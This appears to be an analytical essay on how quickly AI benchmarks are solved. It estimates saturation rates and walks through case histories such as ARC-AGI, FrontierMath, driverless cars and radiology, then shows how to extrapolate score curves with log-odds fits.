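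| Benchmark | Released | Solved | Years open | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphWalks (following links in a long text) | April 2025 | April 2026 | 1.0 | 90% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | November 2023 | December 2024 | 1.1 | 80% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 2024 | 2025–26 | 1.5 | 70% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 2018 | 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 2021 | 2023 | 2 | 50% |
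| EgoSchema (understanding long videos) | 2023 | Still open | Over 2 | 50% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2021 | 2024 | 2.5 | 38% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 2021 | 2024 | 3 | 25% |
| ImageNet (recognising images) | 2012 | 2020 | 8 | 13% |
| ActivityNet (recognising activities in video) | 2015 | Still open | Over 10 | 13% |

At one year, one of ten benchmarks is solved, which leaves 90% unsolved. At 1.1 years, one of the remaining nine is solved, which leaves 90% × 8/9, or 80%. Another is solved before two years, which leaves 70%. At two years, two of the remaining seven are solved, which leaves 70% × 5/7, or 50%. EgoSchema then leaves the calculation because the data include no check of it after it was about two years old, so four benchmarks remain. MMLU is solved at two and a half years, which lowers the estimated unsolved share to 50% × 3/4, or 37.5%.

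The estimated share solved is therefore 10% within one year, 50% within two and 75% within three. Using only the eight solved benchmarks would have given 13%, 63% and 88%.

These figures depend on rough dates. Saturation usually comes after a model reaches 80%, so the six benchmarks from Live in the Future may have passed that threshold earlier than the table shows. The second row below moves each of them half a year earlier. The third row uses the constant hazard fitted to the 52 company-reported benchmarks.

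| Estimate | Solved within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten benchmarks, dates as given | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| Ten benchmarks, six dates moved earlier | 20% | 60% | 73% |
| 52 company-reported benchmarks | 45% | 70% | 83% |

(The three-year figure in the second row is slightly lower than in the first only because EgoSchema drops out at a different point in the sequence.)

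The estimates are fairly close after three years but far apart after one. One likely reason is that the larger list includes benchmarks on which models scored well from the start, making first-year progress look faster. For a task that the best models clearly fail today, the first two rows are a better guide to the next twelve months.

With only ten benchmarks, the two-year figure has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from roughly 20% to 80%. The true uncertainty is larger because scores tend to rise together. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* found that a model that improved on one benchmark generally improved on others of the same type. The ten are also not a random sample, because they are benchmarks that people kept writing about.

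### Which benchmarks enter the record

To predict whether AI will soon handle a particular task, one needs to know how that task differs from the ones that become benchmarks. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, point out that benchmark designers usually choose questions that are clearly answerable and have verifiable answers. They also argue that a question is most useful when its difficulty is close to what the best models can manage. Every model gets much easier questions right and much harder ones wrong.

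Most benchmarks therefore start just beyond what the best models can do, where the next improvement is likely to show. For example, Esposito and Zhang report that models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, within eighteen months of its release. That speed reflects how hard its designers made it as well as how fast AI was improving. Models may be much further from doing a task that people chose because their business needs it.

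Epoch AI says reasoning benchmarks usually consist of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take an expert no more than several hours. It considers this design obsolete because models now do so well on such tests, but it thinks tests that relax any of these constraints still leave models plenty of room to improve. In one informal trial, its staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models got around 40% right, while people seem to be able to do the task in well under half an hour. Few benchmarks include ordinary tasks like this one.

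Publishing a benchmark can also speed up progress on the task. Konwinski (2024), in *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests*, compares a good benchmark to a unit test, a small automatic check that programmers write before the code it tests. He argues that today's best models should do very badly on such a benchmark, so that researchers know where to direct their effort. If this works, models will gain a missing capability sooner when a benchmark measures it.

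Companies then choose which results to publish. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* covers 52 benchmarks and, to keep the work manageable, leaves out more than two hundred others found in reports on other models and in academic studies. Different companies also report different benchmarks. A company has an incentive to feature tests on which its new model has improved, which would make the reported benchmarks look easier to solve than the rest.

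Companies also stop reporting benchmarks once their models do well on them, which has the opposite effect. A list drawn only from this month's announcements would consist mostly of unsolved benchmarks, making AI progress look stalled. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* partly avoids the problem by collecting scores from several generations of models. Akhtar and colleagues required a benchmark to appear in five developer reports, which could exclude tests that models solved too quickly to appear five times, as well as tests so hard that companies never reported them.

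Most benchmarks attract little attention. Of the 3,765 that Ott and colleagues collected, 49% had results from fewer than three dates. Among language datasets that first appeared in their data in 2018, the most popular 22% featured in as many papers as all the others combined. They also estimated, from a sample of 365 papers, that Papers With Code contained only about a third of the record-setting results.

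A benchmark can fall out of use because models solved it or because nobody made progress on it. Wei writes in *Successful language model evals* that people stopped using GLUE and SuperGLUE, for example, because scores saturated too quickly to show big gains. Nobody knows how many forgotten benchmarks current models would pass on the first attempt. Some are probably easy now, so counts that omit them could miss solved benchmarks as well as unsolved ones.

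Successor benchmarks also complicate the count. By the time SWE-bench Verified was close to saturation, researchers had already built SWE-bench Pro, which has harder problems that involve changes to several files. Live in the Future reports a best score of 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, by Claude Opus 4.7. A count would record one benchmark as solved and one as open, but this doesn't clearly show whether AI can fix software bugs, because the two benchmarks test different parts of that skill.

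On balance, these effects probably make the published shares too high as estimates for failures in general, because easy grading, a starting point near the frontier and concentrated research effort all favour a quick solution. The shares are more reasonable for a new benchmark that resembles those counted, with a clear scoring rule and several companies trying to improve on it.

### Benchmarks designed to start near zero

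One objection is that benchmark builders have changed their approach, so the speeds at which older benchmarks were solved no longer apply. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, say that a benchmark on which the top model scores 80% at launch "is already dead", and recommend that the best models start at 0.1% to 10%. They cite Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, who suggests writing questions so hard that a model three times better than today's would still score zero.

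If builders follow this advice, new benchmarks will start further below any threshold than many older ones did. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out, about halfway to 80%. A forecaster who gives a benchmark that starts at 1% the same chance of reaching 80% within a year as the older ones is likely to be too optimistic.

Some benchmarks have been solved quickly despite low early scores. Konwinski wrote in May 2024 that the best system on SWE-bench solved 12.5% of the problems and the second-best 3.8%. Models saturated SWE-bench Verified, a version released that year, in about eighteen months. Scores on MATH rose from about 5% to over 90% in three years. These are famous successes, so they show that quick solutions are possible after a low start, but not how common they are.

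A near-zero score can also come from an obstacle that is easy to remove. shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that benchmark builders should think through every way somebody could raise the score, rather than aim for the lowest possible score at launch, because researchers and models will look for the simplest way. Suppose a benchmark starts at 2% because models misread an unusual answer format. Teaching them the format might solve it in weeks, even if they learn nothing else. When builders keep only the questions that today's models get wrong, some of those failures are also accidents that a slightly different model will avoid.

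Tasks on which every model fails have become harder to find. In Epoch AI's *are ai benchmarks doomed*, a speaker says it used to be "too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero" and now takes more cleverness. Benchmark builders also sometimes misjudge which tasks will stay unsolved. The tasks that every model still fails may therefore be harder than those every model failed in 2021, in which case past solution times would underestimate how long they will take to solve.

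The 2025 benchmarks are still too few and too new to show whether models have begun solving benchmarks more slowly. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* reports that models had solved 3 of the 18 benchmarks from 2025 by that August, almost exactly the number expected from the pace of earlier years. But those benchmarks were four months old on average, and if the yearly rate at which unsolved benchmarks get solved had halved, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of seeing three or more solved by then.

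## Case histories: gaps that closed in months and gaps that stayed open for years

The histories of particular gaps show why one closes in five months and another stays open for a decade better than averages over many benchmarks do. The three ARC-AGI tests are a useful first comparison because the same people built them all. Models took about five years to solve the first and about six months to come close to a perfect score on the third.

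### ARC-AGI-1: four slow years and then a jump

François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in November 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles helps little. Chollet did not predict when machines would succeed.

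*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation behind the tests, describes the results that followed. The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations, and most competitors used the same approach for the next three years. By the start of 2024 the record was 33%. Language models did much worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. At that rate, reaching 85% would have taken more than sixty more years.

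The record then rose quickly for two reasons. One was the 2024 competition, which offered over $1 million in prizes, compared with $20,000 in 2020. Its winner reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly retrains a model on each puzzle's own examples before it answers. The other was reasoning models. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

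The new method mattered far more than model size. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that in March 2026 the newest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they answered without reasoning first. So a forecaster in 2023 would have needed to know that reasoning models were about a year away, and knowing that models were growing quickly would have helped little.

### ARC-AGI-2: a year from launch to saturation

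ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. People need about five minutes per puzzle, and the best models scored below 10% at launch. The 2025 competition ended in November with a top score of 24%, at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The winning team, from NVIDIA, trained a small model on artificially generated puzzles, then retrained it on each test puzzle.

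Commercial models, which are not bound by the competition's computing limits, were already ahead. ARC Prize (2025) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% in December. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% with a refinement harness. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. This one had the model propose a solution, look for mistakes and try again. By March 2026 both older tests were effectively saturated, which The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* credits mostly to such software.

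Practice on similar puzzles probably helped too. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the correct ARC colours for the numbers in the grids, though nobody had told it which colour each number stood for. The foundation concludes that developers' models had seen a lot of ARC material in training, whether or not anyone intended it. Because a program can check answers to these puzzles instantly, a developer can also generate millions of them and train a model on its successful attempts.

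The competition's entrants caught up a year later. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the results of 4 December, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and four teams passed the 85% mark, which nobody had reached in the previous two years. Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to her group's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

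### How ARC-AGI-3 turns play into a score

The third test, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player must discover what the keys do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

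Players score higher by finishing levels in fewer moves. Ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the foundation ranks those who finished it by number of moves and takes a middle performer as the baseline. If the baseline is h moves and a model needs a, the model gets (h/a)² of the credit for that level, capped slightly above full marks. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model needing twice as many moves as the human gets 25% of the credit. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the last.

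These rules push weak scores close to zero. Suppose a model needs three times as many moves as the human baseline. If it finishes all five levels, it scores 1/9, or 11%. If it finishes only the first two, it scores 3/15 of that, or 2.2%, and if it finishes only the first, it scores 0.7%. A model that finishes the first level of every game could therefore score under 1%.

The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs of the public games that the average tester would have scored about 48%.

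The best models scored as follows on the private games that the foundation uses for commercial models:

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
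| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal. In May, a forecaster would have seen no progress on the test since its launch. Four months later, a model scored above 50% under the strictest conditions and nearly 100% under looser ones.

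### Why the harness moves the score so much

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of past moves and brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

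The scoring rule magnifies this kind of handicap. A model that keeps forgetting the rules needs extra moves to rediscover them, and if it takes two and a half times as many moves, it loses 84% of its credit. It also tends to get stuck on the later levels, which are worth the most and depend on what it learned earlier.

GPT-6 Astra shows the same effect. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's settings and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. Keeping a usable memory of the game therefore seems to have mattered more than thinking hard about each move. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

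The headline of Constantin's article is overstated, though. As she says, the widely shared comparison of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixed two harnesses, but the record on the standard harness alone rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. Astra is also a much stronger player than Sol with OpenAI's settings on. Better models and a better memory each account for a large part of the rise.

Some harnesses give a model far more than memory. In the foundation's early experiments, researchers built harnesses around three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet has since accepted general settings that every customer can use, but ruled out any software made for the benchmark or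 containing knowledge of its format.

Training aimed at the format may explain part of the jump to 30.2% in July. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the foundation had published the format, and The Decoder notes that the company could therefore have targeted similar puzzles, but does not show that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a conventional game before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning later said the gains on his test were real and broad but smaller.

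The foundation's competition is a useful check because entrants cannot use a company's servers. They have one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet connection. Tufa Labs won it in December with 72.56%. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard harness, but Tufa Labs used a purpose-built system and was tested on a different set of games. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed.

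### FrontierMath: from 2% to 98%

In November 2024, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a set of original mathematics problems from expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Each has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a program can check. The best models solved under 2% of the problems at launch.

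A month later OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25%. As on ARC-AGI-1, the gain came from a reasoning model using a lot of computing power. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, later measured about 10% for the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

In 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a group of fifty still harder problems. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the private ones that autumn, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% to 31% early in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached about 38% in March. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 and 10 of the 20 that OpenAI can't access, which is evidence against an unfair advantage.

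One of the new solutions was less impressive than it looked. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a model seems to have found a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected the benchmark. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, the company fixed twelve and removed seven. If all 19 had wrong official answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the old version, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would have been about 60% of the highest possible score. Some of the gap that models appeared to have left in March was due to errors in the test.

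The errors also cast doubt on an estimate of how much of FrontierMath models could solve. In October 2025 Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a hundred extra attempts at each of ten problems that it had never solved, and all thousand attempts failed. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* concluded that the models then available would together solve less than 70% of the problems, however many tries they had. But some of the ten problems may have had wrong answers in the key. Newer models have since passed 70%.

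On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that a model solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem that same month, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. FrontierMath had gone from under 2% to saturated in 22 months.

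Epoch AI already had a harder test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which gives models 68 open problems from the list of the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has $300 of computing per problem and must write a proof that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of over $220,000. The best models can probably do better now, because Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved several hundred open problems in the weeks before the article appeared in October.

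### Driverless cars

In 2004 the American military research agency DARPA offered a prize for a car that could drive itself across about 140 miles of desert. The best entry covered a little over seven. A year later five cars finished a similar course. Extrapolating from that jump would have suggested driverless taxis within a few years. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said you could count "on one hand" the years until ordinary people could experience a self-driving car.

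In October 2020, Waymo, the company that Google's project became, gave the public its first chance to hail a car with nobody in the driver's seat, in the suburbs of Phoenix. Brin was therefore about three years late, which is less than most people remember, but the service covered one area with wide roads and good weather. By early 2026 Waymo was giving over 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its cars still operate only within areas the company has prepared, and staff can advise them remotely in situations the software can't handle. Whether the gap has closed depends on whether the threshold is driving in these cities or driving wherever a person could.

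The delay came largely from the number of miles needed to show that a car is safe. American drivers have about 1.09 fatal accidents per hundred million miles. To be 95% confident that a driverless car is no worse, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death, since e^(−275 × 0.0109) is 0.05. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Driving also requires more reliability than ARC, because a model that solved 99% of the puzzles would be the best in the world, while a car that made a serious mistake in 1% of its miles would be unusable.

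### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped start the current era of AI, told a Toronto conference in November 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, although it might take ten, and both deadlines have passed.

Radiologists are still in demand. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 diagnostic radiology places in 2025, as Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The same year, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

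On that narrower reading he was partly right. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software sorted breast X-rays by risk and marked suspicious areas for the doctors. Doctors detected 29% more cancers in the group with the software than in the group without it, and did 44% fewer readings. But a hospital needs someone to read every kind of scan, including those of rare conditions with few training examples, and to take responsibility for the result. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors and overseeing examinations.

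Hinton forecast a capability but drew a conclusion about a job, so the date his forecast came true depends on which of the two is checked. AI already has the capability for some types of X-ray, but it has not yet replaced radiologists.

### Images made to fool a classifier

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make the best image-recognition programs mislabel it. Photographs altered this way are called adversarial images. Researchers repeatedly announced that they had solved the problem. In 2015, for example, Papernot and colleagues reported that a training technique called defensive distillation cut one attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5%. The following year Carlini and Wagner defeated the technique with a stronger attack that worked every time.

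In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making the attacker's calculations harder without making the classifier more robust. The researchers' attacks completely defeated six of those seven and partly defeated the other.

Image classifiers have improved slowly but steadily against strong attacks. The usual test uses tiny photographs of ten kinds of object and lets an attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Such an attacker can cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The best defence's score rose from about 45% in 2017 to 74% in 2024, or roughly 4 points a year. Bartoldson and colleagues, who set the 2024 record, estimated that people would score only about 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer clearly show the original object.

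This task is entirely digital and every attempt is easy to score, so it has many of the advantages of ARC-AGI. But here an attacker chooses the test images after seeing the model. A defence that is right on 99.9% of random images may still fail on the one an attacker constructs, so a good score only shows that it has survived the attacks people have thought of so far.

### Robots in the home

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", which would have included housework by 1985. Shops have sold robot vacuum cleaners since 2002, but robots that can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen are still at the research stage. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition of fifty long simulated household tasks, the winning system scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. That October the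 company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid home robot, and planned to have remote human operators guide it through chores it had not learned.

Robots do better in factories. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. The parts are known in advance and the line is arranged so that they arrive predictably, while a house offers neither advantage. Even at 96%, a robot would have only a 44% chance of handling twenty dishes without a mistake, if its errors were independent.

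Robots also learn more slowly than chatbots because they have to practise in the physical world. A model can attempt a million maths problems overnight, but a robot arm can practise only as fast as it can move, and it can break things. Simulation partly solves this, but it misses the details of friction and soft objects that make housework difficult.

### Reading an analogue clock

Chatbots have accepted pictures since 2023, but most still could not read a clock in 2025. When ClockBench came out that September, the best model read 13% of the clocks correctly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the best model at 50.1%, against 90.1% for people. Clock reading looks slow only by comparison with everything else that models learned in those years. The best score rose 37 points in about seven months, and at that pace it would pass 80% before the end of 2026.

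No one had made a confident public forecast about clock reading, probably because no one found it interesting until models failed at it. In 2022, computer scientists at Oxford had already trained a specialised program to read clocks in ordinary photographs. Models failed because nobody had trained them for the task, so a developer could have fixed this fairly cheaply.

### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

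The fast cases have four things in common. A program can grade the answers cheaply, all of the work happens on a computer, an occasional error does no lasting damage, and companies with a lot of money wanted to do well. Every slow case lacked at least one of these for a long time:

| Case | Time taken | Cheap automatic grading | Fully digital | Tolerates errors | Commercial attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
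| ARC-AGI-2 and 3 | About 6 to 12 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Heavy |
| FrontierMath | 22 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Heavy |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5 years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little before 2024 |
| Clock reading | Half solved by spring 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Adversarial images | Open since 2013 | Only for known attacks | Yes | No | Little |
| Radiology | Open as a job since 2016 | Partly | Partly | No | Heavy |
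| Driverless cars | 16 years to the first public service | No | No | No | Heavy |
| Household robots | Open since 1965 | No | No | Partly | Recent |

Ease of grading probably matters most, because developers use grades both to measure progress and to train the model on its own successful attempts. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field if they already know enough about it and the field gives exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Which fields are automated first then depends on money, since the checking software is expensive to build. Mint makes a similar point about mathematics, where models could learn from their mistakes because answers are either right or wrong.

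Money alone is not enough to close a gap quickly. Driverless cars ran late even though companies spent billions of dollars on them the whole time. Having answers that are easy to grade is not enough either, since ARC-AGI-1 had them from the start and scores hardly rose for four years. Solving that test took a new method, and the four features don't help predict when a new method will appear.

A gap can also close quickly without exact grading. Image generators went from blurry shapes to convincing photographs in a few years, although no program can mark a picture as correct. They had billions of captioned images to learn from, and perhaps enough examples can make up for the lack of exact grading. Other gaps may stay open even when conditions look favorable. ActivityNet, the video test from 2015, is digital, easy to score and forgiving of mistakes, but it was still open ten years later.

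Eight rows are also very little evidence. If the four features had nothing to do with speed, and separate coin tosses decided which features each case had, a case would lack at least one feature 15 times out of 16. All six slow cases would each lack at least one 68% of the time. That every slow case lacks a feature is therefore almost no evidence that the features affect speed.

The fast cases are more striking, since a random case would have all four features only one time in sixteen. But the ARC tests and FrontierMath are hardly independent, because the same few companies solved them with the same models over the same two years. Benchmark designers also choose tasks that are digital and easy to grade. Hindsight may have biased the doubtful entries, such as whether radiology is "partly" digital, toward the theory.

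Mathematics has a small example of a better method. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* argues that AI's recent solutions to open problems fall short of a systematic study, because companies announce the problems their models solved and seldom list those they tried. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their problems before testing any model and gave every model the same budget. Testing the four features this way would mean rating several hundred benchmarks on each feature at launch, then waiting to see how long the gaps take to close. Until someone does that, the features are a sensible reason to prefer one reference class over another, such as comparing a missing household skill with driverless cars rather than with GPQA, but they are too weak to predict how many years a gap will last.

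## Extrapolating score curves to date a future capability

Once models begin to make progress on a benchmark, a forecaster can fit a curve to the frontier score over time and see when it crosses a threshold, without having to rely on how long other benchmarks took. The predicted date depends heavily on the shape of the curve and on whether the test stays the same while scores rise.

### Turning an S-curve into a straight line

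Benchmark scores range from 0% to 100% and usually change fastest in the middle. Most benchmarks contain a few easy tasks, a few very hard ones and many in between, so a model that improves steadily gains few extra tasks at first, then many, then few again. Its scores over time form an S-curve.

Converting scores to log-odds turns an S-shaped score curve into a straight line. If a model gets a share p of the tasks right, its odds of success are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. Each unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so moving from 50% to 73% counts as much progress as moving from 90% to 96%. The method assumes that log-odds rise by the same amount every year.

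*OSWorld*, from the University of Hong Kong and three partner institutions, is a good worked example. In each of its 369 tasks, a model operates a real desktop computer, and a program checks whether the machine ends up in the right state. According to Steel.dev, people scored 72.36% in the original results and the best model scored 12.24%.

Take 24.5% as the best score at the end of 2024 and 72.6% as the best a year later. Then:

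- logit(0.245) = ln(0.245/0.755) = −1.13
- logit(0.726) = ln(0.726/0.274) = 0.97

That is a gain of 2.1 log-odds units in a year. A score of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, which leaves 1.22 units to go. At the same rate, models should reach 90% in 0.58 years, around the end of July 2026.

The forecast was right, or very nearly. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which copies the official results, listed the top agent at 90.2% on 7 August 2026. Claude Fable 5, using only the graphical interface, had 86.0%, about two months behind the forecast.

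A straight line through the raw scores rises 48.1 points a year. It reaches 90% in mid-May and 100% in the last week of July, when the best agent still scored close to 90%. By the end of the year it would reach 121%.

### How fragile the forecast was

One good forecast on one benchmark is weak evidence for the method, which would have failed a year earlier. When OSWorld appeared in April 2024, its best model scored 12.24%, and by that December the record was 24.5%. Extrapolating that rate, about 1.2 units a year, would have predicted a 2025 record of 51% and a score of 90% in November 2027, well over a year too late. The rate nearly doubled in 2025, which could not have been predicted from the 2024 scores.

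The projected date also depends on the starting score. Codesota's *OSWorld* page lists 38.1% for an OpenAI agent announced in January 2025, weeks after the 24.5% score. Starting from 38.1% gives a rate of about 1.6 units and moves the projected date for reaching 90% from July to October 2026.

The test also changed between the two dates. In July 2025 its designers fixed faulty tasks, renamed it OSWorld-Verified and asked people to compare results only with the new scores. Epoch AI found that the update altered most of the task instructions, and that about 10% of them have changed since. If the repairs alone had raised an old agent's score from 24.5% to 29.5%, real progress would have been slower than it looked, and the forecast would move to the end of August.

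Tasks that no model can pass, because the answer key is wrong or the instructions are impossible, put a ceiling on the score. If the ceiling is c and the score is p, the quantity to extrapolate is ln(p/(c − p)). If 5% of OSWorld's tasks are broken, extrapolating from the same two scores gives 90% in early October. If 10% are broken, no model ever reaches 90%, and the curve is at 85% at the end of July, about Claude Fable 5's score. A 5% error rate barely matters when scores are near 30%, but near the ceiling it can determine whether a model can reach the threshold at all.

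The top agent scored 90.2% on OSWorld, so the benchmark's ceiling is at least that high. But Epoch AI notes that about 10% of the tasks rely on live data, so the ceiling may move from month to month as that data changes.

This problem is worse with figures from real work, where nobody holds the tasks fixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. If the log-odds of success keep rising at that rate, about 1.8 a year, the agents will reach 80% around August 2027. However, a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), relays OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. The agents are improving faster than the scores show if staff now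 delegate harder tasks, and more slowly if staff have learned which tasks to avoid delegating.

### Choosing a curve from a handful of points

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tests how well benchmark records support one shape of curve over another. It fits three curves to the running best score on each of five benchmarks up to December 2025. The first is the logistic, the symmetrical S-curve that the log-odds method assumes, with an adjustable floor and ceiling. The second is the Gompertz, an S-curve that climbs quickly and flattens slowly, and the third is a straight line.

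The paper compares the curves with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable numbers. A lower score is better, and a curve that scores d points higher than another has e^(−d/2) times its support.

| Benchmark | Records | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, line | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
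| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | – |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | – |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

An S-curve (logistic) fits clearly better than a straight line only on GPQA Diamond, where the line has less than 1% of the logistic's support. On MATH the line fits much better, although it must eventually pass 100%. On MMLU the line has 58% of the logistic's support, which is too close to choose between them. The estimated ceilings are even less reliable. HumanEval's is impossible, and GPQA's 92% was exceeded in less than a year, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 96.3% by October 2026. A forecaster who trusted that ceiling would have concluded that models had stopped improving on GPQA.

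Scores from before a curve starts to flatten give almost no information about its ceiling, so small changes in them can produce very different fitted ceilings. Setting the ceiling from an audit of the benchmark's questions is usually safer than estimating it from the fit.

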